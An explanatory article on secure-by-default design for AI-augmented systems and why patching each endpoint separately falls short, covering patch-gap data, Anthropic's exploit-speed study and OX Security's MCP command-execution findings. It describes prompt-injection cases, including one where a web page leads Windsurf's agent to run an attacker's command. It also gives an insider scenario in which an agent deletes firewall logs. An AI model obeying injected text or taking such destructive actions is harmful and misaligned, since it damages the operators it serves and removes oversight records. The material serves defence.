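# Secure-by-default design for AI-augmented systems and the limits of endpoint-level patching

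## What secure by default and endpoint-level patching mean

A product is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, before the buyer changes any settings. The idea is a general one in computer security, and since 2023 government agencies have applied it to products that contain an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Suppose a vendor delivers an office assistant that reads mail, keeps calendars and answers questions about company documents. It has access to every mailbox and calendar in the company and permission to send mail to anyone outside. The assistant works immediately, but it is not secure by default, because an administrator must change the settings listed in an accompanying hardening guide to make it safe.

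Now suppose the vendor delivers the same assistant so that it can see only the mail and calendar of the person asking, and can draft messages but not send them. This time the document explains how to widen the access and what risk each step adds. Both deliveries contain the same code, and a diligent administrator could configure either one to the same final state. But if the administrator is busy or never opens the document, the broad assistant stays exposed, while the narrow one is only less useful than it could be.

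Both the broad version of the assistant and the unread hardening guide are realistic. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives examples of excessive permission that include a calendar bot with access to all meeting data and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, notes that many organisations do not know hardening guides exist, and that attackers can use the guides to find insecure features. It recommends replacing them with "loosening guides", which is the kind of guide the narrow assistant comes with.

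### Two terms that come apart

Secure by design, the wider term, means that security is a requirement of the architecture from the start. Secure by default means that the product is safe as delivered, and a user must act deliberately to make it less safe. CISA adds that protection that costs extra does not count as a default. If an assistant's audit log is a paid option, many buyers will receive the assistant without one.

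In practice, a system can have a secure design without secure defaults, or the reverse. CISA classes secure by default as a form of secure by design, which would seem to rule out good defaults on a bad design. For example, an assistant could have a sound design but unsafe defaults. Its software can check every request against the user's permissions and run every tool in isolation from the rest of the network, but the installer leaves both protections off because they complicate the setup.

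The opposite case, a good default on a weak design, is easier to miss. Here the assistant arrives with its main feature, sending email, switched off. This protects the buyer only until a user switches it on. After that, the only safeguard against leaking a confidential document is a sentence in the model's instructions telling it not to forward such documents. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reject controls of this kind in guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They argue that people can talk a model out of its instructions, so the restriction has to be in the software that fetches the data.

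A product with either property can still have flaws. CISA acknowledges that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities, but it recommends them, arguing that a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes that manufacturers, rather than their customers, can remove.

### Fail-safe defaults, from 1975 to the present guidance

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for safe defaults in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only where a rule permits it, instead of granting all access that no rule forbids. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting the principle in 1965.

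Saltzer and Schroeder preferred permission to prohibition partly because it makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. When a system works by permission, a mistake usually locks out somebody who should have access, and that person's complaint quickly exposes the fault. A mistake in a system that works by prohibition lets in somebody who should be kept out, which normal use may never reveal. They added that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, so it is safer to refuse access to those objects by default. Much the same reasoning applies to the office assistant. If the company adds a new document store next year, the broad assistant may be able to read it the same day, while the narrow one cannot read it until somebody decides that it should.

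Fail-safe defaults was one of eight principles. The other seven were these:

- *Least privilege*: each program and each user has only the access its present task needs.
- *Complete mediation*: the system checks every access to every object, and treats remembered answers to earlier checks with suspicion.
- *Economy of mechanism*: the protective machinery is small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.
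- *Open design*: safety rests on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard, and not on keeping the design secret.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, an action needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold.
- *Least common mechanism*: users share as little machinery as possible, because every shared part is a possible path between them.
- *Psychological acceptability*: protection is easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

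Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. AI products give plenty of reason for review. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can later exploit the stale approval to carry out unauthorised actions. This plainly breaches complete mediation. AI products follow the principle of least common mechanism even less, because an application that rents its model from a large developer shares its most important part with every other customer of that developer.

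The modern vocabulary dates from 2023. The first edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published on 13 April, urged manufacturers to put security first during design and to include protection out of the box at no extra charge. The October edition stated that its principles also cover makers of AI systems and models. More than 200 software manufacturers later joined CISA's secure-by-design pledge. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and many foreign partners. The guidelines advise providers to make the most secure option the default and to have users opt in to riskier capabilities after an explanation. These documents are advisory; binding duties come from separate legislation, such as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

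In their 2026 guidance, under the heading "Secure by default", the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask operators to configure agents to stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. On this reading, the term is slightly broader and also covers what the system does in cases nobody foresaw.

### What is inside an AI-augmented system, and who controls it

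An AI-augmented system is ordinary software in which an AI model interprets input, produces content or code, or chooses actions. The model is an agent when it uses tools to carry out a task in several steps that it has some freedom to choose. The office assistant is an agent if it can look up a free hour, move a meeting and notify the participants on its own.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, assigns duties to developers, system operators, data custodians (who control permissions over data) and end-users, and allows one organisation to hold several of these roles. It counts both the company that trains a model and the company that adapts it as developers. It helps to separate these two when discussing patching, because they can change different things. The model developer trains the model, the application builder builds a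 product from it, the operator runs that product in an organisation, and the user gives it tasks.

| Part | In the office assistant | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads text and selects the next step | The model developer trains and updates it; the application builder chooses which one to use |
| Instructions | The system prompt (standing text that sets the model's task and rules) and each request | The builder writes the system prompt, sometimes with additions from the operator; the user types the requests |
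| Retrieved data | Emails, documents and web pages that the software places before the model | The operator chooses the sources; outsiders write much of the content |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant keeps from earlier sessions | The builder designs it; the operator sets what it may keep; use fills it |
| Tools | Functions that search, send mail or change a calendar | The builder or a third party writes them; the operator enables them |
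| Credentials | Keys and tokens that open other systems to the assistant | The operator issues them; a user may lend their own |
| Surrounding software | Code that assembles the model's input, checks permissions, runs the tools and keeps logs | The builder, relying on libraries by other people |

No single party controls all seven parts. The operator can withdraw a credential in a minute but cannot alter the model, and the model developer, who can retrain it, does not know which mailboxes it will reach. In 2023, the UK NCSC and its partners noted that arrangements with one provider and one user were becoming uncommon, and that people further down the chain often lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks they take on. They concluded that whoever provides a component should take responsibility for the security of those further down.

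Retrieved data differs from the other rows in the table because anyone who can send the company an email can put text in front of the model. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email containing text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications. Help Net Security reports that the problem arises even in applications that have no tools.

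The amount of harm depends mostly on the agent's tools and credentials. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent installs patches on company devices and has broad write access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach or damage after compromising one part of a system. Least privilege is the main way to limit it. An agent without write access to the logs could not have deleted them, however persuasive the request.

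### Flaws, fixes and endpoints

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner has not allowed. A patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. Suppose the office assistant opens PDF attachments with a free software library, and a malformed file can make the library run code hidden in it. That flaw is a vulnerability, and the corrected version of the library is the patch.

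Suppose further that attackers start sending such files on 1 March, the library's maintainers disclose the flaw and release a fix on 10 March, and one company installs the fix on 31 March. Until 10 March the flaw is a zero-day, one that attackers use before a fix exists. From then on it is an N-day, a publicly known flaw that remains unpatched on some systems. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system, so this company's gap is 21 days. Another company that installs the fix on 11 March has a gap of one day.

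The period of danger differs from the patch gap. This company was open to attack for 30 days, and no patch was available for the first nine. It could have ended the danger sooner, without a patch, by blocking PDF attachments. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring the period of danger directly, as the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before some control contains it.

Two public records track software vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier for one known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in many Java programs. CISA cautions against holding a high number of CVEs against a product, because it can also mean that people are testing the product well. CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.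 The PDF flaw would be a candidate for it because of the attacks in March. An equally severe flaw that nobody had yet exploited would have a CVE number but would not be in the catalogue.

An endpoint usually means a device, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. Here it also covers each application built on a shared component, meaning a model, library, protocol or service that many systems depend on. One such component is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. People dispute how far the standard is to blame for flaws in those connections. We need the wider definition because AI products repeat the problem of unpatched devices at the application level. If thirty products use the same PDF library and a hundred companies run each product, there are 3,000 installations to maintain.

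Endpoint-level patching means correcting a known flaw separately at each endpoint while leaving its shared source unchanged. The makers of the thirty products might each write a filter that rejects the malformed files, but even if every filter works, a thirty-first product built on the library would still have the flaw. The same problem arises when thirty builders who share a model each add a line to their own system prompts against a trick that works on that model. Correcting the library is better, but the correction doesn't protect an installation until somebody applies it, and CISA notes that manufacturers have historically left this work to customers, at the customers' expense. Systemic risk therefore remains, meaning the risk that one cause makes many systems fail together or that one failure spreads to others.

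### The life of a system

The stage of a product's life at which a flaw is fixed determines how many endpoints need attention, so the order of the stages matters. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* acknowledges that international frameworks don't define the AI life cycle consistently. It uses five phases, as ETSI does, while the UK NCSC's guidelines use four and stop at operation and maintenance. A workable sequence is design, development, release, operation and retirement.

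During design, the builder of the office assistant decides whether it should be able to send mail at all and which part of the software will enforce the limits. During development, the builder chooses the model and libraries, writes the code and tests the product. At release, the vendor fixes the settings that buyers receive, and the broad and narrow assistants begin to differ. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend moving safety and security work towards the earlier of these stages, which software engineers call a "shift left".

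Patching happens during operation, and with AI it is not always straightforward. Under the ETSI standard, developers supply security updates "where possible" and notify the operators, who deliver them to users. If no update is possible, developers need another plan to limit the risk. ETSI also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing, which temporarily returns the system to development.

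Retirement is the easiest stage to forget. ETSI requires whoever decommissions a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Credentials also need to be revoked. If the company stops using the office assistant but leaves its mail token active, anyone who finds the token can still read the mail.

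## Measuring how much protection patching gives

A flaw usually goes through several queues before anyone installs a patch for it. In the earlier example of the PDF library inside the office assistant, a security team could instead find the flaw before any attacker does, by running an AI model over the library's source code for an afternoon.

Someone then has to triage the finding by reproducing the fault, checking that it is a real vulnerability and judging how serious it is. If it is real, the team reports it privately to the volunteers who maintain the library. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention under which finders withhold the details for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers produce one sooner. Writing a patch takes two weeks on average for the more serious flaws that Anthropic's model has found.

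Many open-source projects work in public, so anyone can read a fix in the project's code before there is a release to install. After the release comes out, the makers of the thirty products that contain the library each have to ship a new version, and every company that runs one of those products has to test and install it. Attackers can start work as soon as the fix is visible, and they have until each company installs the new version to use what they learn. Delays before the fix appears are less dangerous, unless somebody else finds the same flaw in the meantime.

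### Findings, reports and fixes

Project Glasswing gives an idea of how long the early queues have become. The AI company Anthropic launched it in April 2026 with about 50 partner organisations, which use its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and counts what happens to each finding. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the open-source work:

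| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the outside review |
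| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Fixed | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a correction, as far as Anthropic knows |

About one in eight reported flaws had a fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, copied totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed, or about one in sixteen. The proportion fixed has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", which can mislead because, as Coopersmith points out, it means that the maintainers know about them, not that the public does. Users also may not have installed the fixes counted in the last row.

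A shortage of people slows patching. Anthropic calls independent human triage the rate-limiting step, and several maintainers have asked the company to send its reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes at cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and at HackerOne to a similar backlog. Companies that own the code they are fixing can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

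The totals should be read with some caution. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability information vendor VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings after an update in late August. The dashboard then showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger showed only 202, along with 245 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had already patched the flaws in another 18 findings before Anthropic reported them.

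Anthropic has since conceded part of this in *About this dashboard* (2026), which explains that three totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. The confirmation rate, 94.2% of reviewed findings, includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. It also comes from findings that Anthropic had prioritised for seriousness, so nobody should apply it to all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slower, measure.

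### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

Attackers can compare software before and after a patch to learn where to look for the flaw. Turning that clue into a working attack used to require scarce experts. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. But an older analysis on Google Cloud's site found that when attackers first exploited a flaw after its patch, they often did so within hours or a few days.

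In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how far AI models shorten this work. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave Claude models the sort of material that an attacker has when a correction becomes public. They ran two sets of tests:

- *Firefox*: 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Six models could read the source code of each correction, but had no internet access and did not see the private bug report.
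- *Windows*: 21 patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public advisories.

The study recorded two outcomes, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one. A model *triggered* a flaw if it could make the vulnerable version crash on demand, which proves it had found the fault. It produced a *complete exploit* only if it also gained the control the flaw makes possible. In Firefox, that meant reading a secret file the engine should not be able to reach. In Windows, it meant going from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Opus 4.8, the next best.

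| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time Mythos Preview needed to trigger them | 12 minutes for the first, about 3 hours for all | 31 minutes for the first, under 6 hours for all |
| Complete exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws Opus 4.8 triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Complete exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

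The 31-minute result was a crash, although Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes it as a "proof-of-concept exploit". Complete exploits took longer and cost more. The first one for Firefox took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. In Windows, triggering the 18 flaws cost about $2,200 in usage fees, while the eight complete exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

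The times are also easy to misread. Xiao and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every patch and counted the fastest success, so "all eight in 12 hours" applies only if the attempts run in parallel. The Windows times also exclude about two hours of preprocessing for the whole set. But luck does not explain the results. When they repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so on one.

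The tests were easier than a real campaign in several ways. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. All the Windows flaws were useful only to an attacker who could already run a program on the machine. The study did not include finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection, all of which a real attacker has to do. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help.

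Even with these limits, Mythos Preview would have had some exploits ready before users could get the patches. Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart, yet the median wait between a visible fix and the release containing it was 19 days. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited fastest, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could get the fixed version. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

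The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using a vendor's exploitability ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

### The monthly supply of fixes

While the time available for patching has shrunk, the number of flaws to patch has grown. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), reprints the monthly counts kept by the technology site BleepingComputer:

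| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| February | 63 | 59 |
| March | 57 | 83 |
| April | 126 | 165 |
| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

The 2025 column adds up to 1,111 and the 2026 column to 5,425, although the printed total for 2026 is 5,155 and Krebs on Security (2026) reports "more than 5,100". By any of these figures, Microsoft fixed four to five times as many flaws in 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The company credits advances in AI for finding many of them.

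Krebs on Security counts 1,093 flaws for November alone, while Infosecurity Magazine (2026) counts 1,235 because it also includes 142 flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Microsoft's release notes list 1,094 flaws, of which 1,093 have a severity rating. Lambert (2026), in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*, reaches 1,240 by adding 165 republished fixes for Chromium, the browser on which Edge is built, and leaving out 19 others.

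October was larger than November on both counts, although Infosecurity Magazine calls November a record. The fall from October to November was probably steeper than the table suggests. Splashtop gives Microsoft's own totals as 974 for September, 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November, so BleepingComputer seems to have counted November more broadly than September and October.

Companies have to install fewer patches than these totals, because Microsoft bundles its fixes. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026) lists one standard update for each version of Windows 11. In November, seven updates covered 174 flaws in Office, and a single update covered nine in the Exchange mail server. As with CVE counts in general, a higher number does not mean worse software. But a bundle with more fixes changes more code, which companies have to test, and gives attackers more corrections to study.

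### Four measurements of speed that do not agree

Published figures for patching speed differ widely because each organisation timed something different. CyberScoop, reporting on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Moody's Ratings' *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026) gives 87 days for flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. The security company Qualys contributed data to Verizon's study, but its own report, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), gives a median of nine days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released.

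| Figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, through CyberScoop: median 43 days | An organisation detects the flaw | It has fully patched the flaw | More than 13,000 organisations |
| Qualys: median 9 days | A scan first finds the flaw on a machine | The flaw is gone from that machine | KEV flaws, but only where somebody fixed them |
| Qualys: 35% open after 28 days | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | The flaw is gone from that machine | All recorded cases of KEV flaws, fixed or not |
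| Moody's Ratings: 87 days for half to disappear | A scan from outside first sees the flaw | Outside scans no longer see it | Internet-facing systems of about 9,500 organisations that issue debt |
| Mandiant: mean of −7 days | The vendor releases a patch | Attackers first exploit the flaw | Flaws that attackers did exploit |

The nine-day median is the most favourable figure because it leaves out every unpatched machine. If a company fixes 60 machines within nine days and never touches the other 40, its median for completed fixes is at most nine days. Qualys acknowledges this, so it prefers to report the share of cases still open. Qualys also counts each laptop separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as open until the organisation has fully dealt with it. One forgotten server can therefore add weeks to Verizon's figure and hardly change the Qualys median. CyberScoop also reports that organisations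 fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

Moody's scans systems from outside, so a flaw also disappears from its data if a company takes the system off the internet without patching it. The scans can detect only about 35% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. The useful result is that half of the flaws attackers had used for ransomware disappeared within 59 days, compared with 107 days for flaws outside the catalogue. This suggests that organisations prioritise the more dangerous flaws.

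Mandiant's mean time to exploit of −7 days does not show that patching usually comes too late. Suppose that attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another nine days after its patch and a third 30 days after. The mean is −7 days, although a fast patcher could have stopped two of the three. The trend is more informative. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the mean as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. Moody's Ratings reports that another company, Flashpoint, puts the average time from public disclosure to first observed exploitation at 44 days in 2025. That is also a "time to exploit", but it has a different starting point, so subtracting either number from a patching time would be meaningless.

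All the installation data also comes from before anyone in these studies had received a thousand Microsoft fixes in a month. Verizon's data covers incidents up to October 2025, the Qualys curve ends in the same month, and Moody's published in April 2026. The Qualys figures were already worsening. The share of cases still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35% in a year, while the number of cases grew by 78%. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that the teams had more to fix than they could handle and had not slowed down. Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends as the remedy, but the evidence of decline doesn't depend on accepting that advice.

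### How many machines are still open on day five

A simple calculation shows what such speeds mean for an organisation. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines with the same flaw and needs 43 days to patch half of them. This borrows Verizon's number for illustration only, since Verizon timed the full patching of a flaw. Suppose also that the rate is constant, so that each day the company patches the same proportion of the machines that remain. The share still open after *t* days is then

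S(t) = 2^(−t/43)

The formula gives one half after 43 days and one quarter after 86. On day 5 it gives 2^(−5/43), or about 0.92, so roughly 9,200 of the 10,000 machines are still open. The company is patching about 1.6% of the remaining machines each day, which by day 5 has barely reduced the number that an attacker with a working exploit could target.

Even if the company doubled its speed and patched half its machines in 21.5 days, about 8,500 would still be unpatched on day 5. To get that number down to 1,000 by then, it would have to patch half of the remaining machines every day and a half.

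Faster patching helps much more against later attacks. One way to measure this is to add up the time each machine spends unpatched. At the original speed, the total is 10,000 × 43 / ln 2, or about 620,000 machine-days, an average of 62 days per machine. Doubling the speed halves the total. An organisation that faces attacks spread evenly over several months therefore gains a lot from patching faster, even if it gains little against an attack in the first week.

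Real patching doesn't keep up a constant rate. The table compares the latest Qualys curve with a constant-rate curve that matches it on day 28.

| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Open in the Qualys data | Open at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| 364 | 9.0% | Almost none |

On the Qualys curve, a company with 10,000 machines would still have about 900 unpatched at the end of the year, whereas at a constant rate it would have finished patching well before then. That 9% amounts to about 47 million cases across the customers in the data, and the number was barely falling by then.

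The tail is long because machines are patched at different rates. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 update quickly, with half of those remaining patched each week, while it takes a year to patch half of the other 2,000. After 28 days about 2,400 machines are unpatched, and almost 1,900 of these belong to the slow group. After a year about 1,000 are unpatched, all of them slow. Each group keeps the same pace throughout, and the average rate falls only because the fast machines have dropped out of the count.

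Some machines are patched slowly because they have no clear owner, or because they run old software that a new version would break. Others do work so important that the company allows changes only at fixed times. Moody's Ratings adds that patches for industrial equipment need long testing, can interrupt production and may not exist for older systems.

These remaining flaws may matter more than the median. Moody's Ratings found more breaches in sectors where more organisations had KEV flaws that stayed open for 45 days or longer, but no clear link between breaches and average patching speed. This is a correlation between sectors, and those with many internet-facing systems would tend to have both more breaches and more long-open flaws. The proposed explanation is still plausible, because an attacker needs only one way in and an old, neglected flaw can provide it. In an average month of 2025,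 more than a quarter of the organisations had a KEV flaw that had been visible from outside for over a year.

### What patching achieves, and what it leaves

The case for patching begins with how few flaws attackers use. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security in November that vendors and researchers had registered some 95,000 CVEs in 2026, while CISA had added only 217 flaws to the KEV catalogue, or about one for every 440 CVEs. The true ratio for 2026 flaws may be lower, because CISA sometimes adds older ones, but the catalogue also omits exploitation that CISA doesn't know about. SecurityBrief UK reports that Qualys similarly singled out 357 of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, or 0.74%, as the serious risks.

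According to Moody's Ratings, CISA added an average of 20 flaws a month to the catalogue in 2025, when there were nearly 48,000 new CVEs. In 2026 the number of CVEs roughly doubled, but CISA's additions stayed at about 21 a month. So far, then, the increase in newly found flaws has not led to a similar increase in known attacks. This counts against the most alarming reading of the N-day study, that every published fix will soon become an attack. But it offers only weak reassurance about the future, because the catalogue records attacks after they happen, and exploits that cost $2,000 each could make it worthwhile for criminals to attack flaws they now ignore.

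Because so few flaws are exploited, good prioritisation can remove much of the danger, and automatic updates can deal with many of the rest. Roughly four in ten of this year's exploited flaws were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where Goettl expects continuous patching to close them quickly. Automatic updates can also protect machines sooner. Windows Autopatch forces a restart on day 11, when the company in the example would still have about 8,400 vulnerable machines.

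A patch released after attacks begin is still useful, because the first attacker is rarely the only one. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before a patch existed. According to Help Net Security, three more groups began exploiting it after Microsoft released one. A company that escaped the first attacks and patched promptly was protected from that flaw when the later groups arrived.

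Picking the right flaws in advance is harder than it looks from these numbers. Attackers were already using just one of the flaws in Microsoft's November release, a weakness in Outlook that can leak a form of the user's login secret. It was also the only one that Microsoft rated as low as "moderate", so a company that worked through the list by severity would have reached it last. Waiting for CISA's list avoids this mistake but means acting after somebody has been attacked. In the latest Qualys data, organisations had fixed 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw.

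Installing patches quickly doesn't help before a patch exists. Qualys examined 52 prominent vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited 26 of them before public disclosure, though the sample is skewed towards flaws that attracted attention. One was in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Exploits for it were circulating 110 days before disclosure, and organisations then took an average of 137 days to fix it.

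Many intrusions also don't depend on a software flaw. Verizon (2026) found that exploitation of vulnerabilities began 31% of breaches, making it the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives 32% for the intrusions its staff investigated. In both samples, about two-thirds began in some other way, such as with a stolen password or a persuasive phone call. Patching doesn't prevent those, although it can limit what an intruder does next. Some flaws also remain even when a company updates its machines promptly, because no patch it can install removes them.

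## Finding the shared cause of many separate flaws

Sometimes a company has no patch to install because a flaw comes from a shared component whose maintainers do not consider it a flaw. Each product that uses the component then gets its own CVE number and its own fix, if any. A security team that works through its list one entry at a time may never notice that a dozen entries have the same cause.

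One cause can reach many products in at least three ways:

- *An inherited default*: a component behaves in a certain way unless the builder changes it, and most builders leave it alone.
- *Copied code*: a builder pastes part of one program into another, and later corrections to the original do not reach the copy.
- *Trust passed between connected systems*: one program accepts instructions from a second program that it trusts, although the second took them from a stranger.

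According to GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a University of Oxford publication, systems that share a model also inherit its weakness to maliciously crafted text, one of several AI flaws that can spread from system to system.

### What the MCP kits do with a command

A dispute over MCP in April 2026 was about an inherited default. In MCP's terms, the AI application is the client, and a program that offers it a tool, such as a calendar search, is a server. The server is often a small program on the same computer as the client. These local connections use STDIO (standard input/output), the ordinary channel for passing text between programs on one machine.

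Few builders write the connection themselves. They use one of the official software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code in languages such as Python and Java. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes what a kit does with a local server:

1. The application gives the kit a command and its arguments, such as "python" and "myapp.py", which usually come from a configuration file.
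2. The kit passes them to the operating system, which runs the program.
3. If the program answers as an MCP server should, the kit opens the connection.
4. If it doesn't, the kit returns an error.

By the time the error appears, the program has already run. A command that deletes files would delete them and then fail to connect.

This is harmless when the developer writes the command and nobody else can change it. MCP began in that setting. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now governs the standard, its designers pictured a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a server process on the same machine. The person who chose the command owned the computer it ran on. Developers later put the same kits into web applications, where a stranger may fill in the command and it runs on somebody else's computer.

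### What OX Security found and counted

OX Security, which sells software security tools, looked for products that let outsiders supply the command. Many had a settings page for adding MCP servers, and the kit passed whatever a visitor typed there to the operating system. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gave any visitor a session token without a login. OX found 915 copies on the public internet. It reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

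Other products hid the STDIO option from the settings page, but their servers still accepted it if someone edited the request. Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, had a passed-trust flaw. Text on a malicious web page could lead the agent to add a server to the editor's MCP configuration file, and the editor then ran that server's command without asking the user.

The results for individual products come from OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* and the longer OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*:

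| Product | Who could supply the command | What OX lists as the response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Anyone, because registration is open | Patched, with no fixed version named |
| DocsGPT | Anyone who edited a request | Patched on the hosted service; version 0.15.0, then the latest to download, still affected |
| Letta | A logged-in user who edited a request | Patched on the hosted service; all downloadable versions affected |
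| Upsonic | A user, through the arguments of a permitted program | A warning, from version 0.72.0 |
| LangFlow | Any visitor | No fix listed |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Any visitor who could reach the application | Reported, with no fix listed |
| Windsurf | The author of a malicious web page | Reported, with no fix listed |

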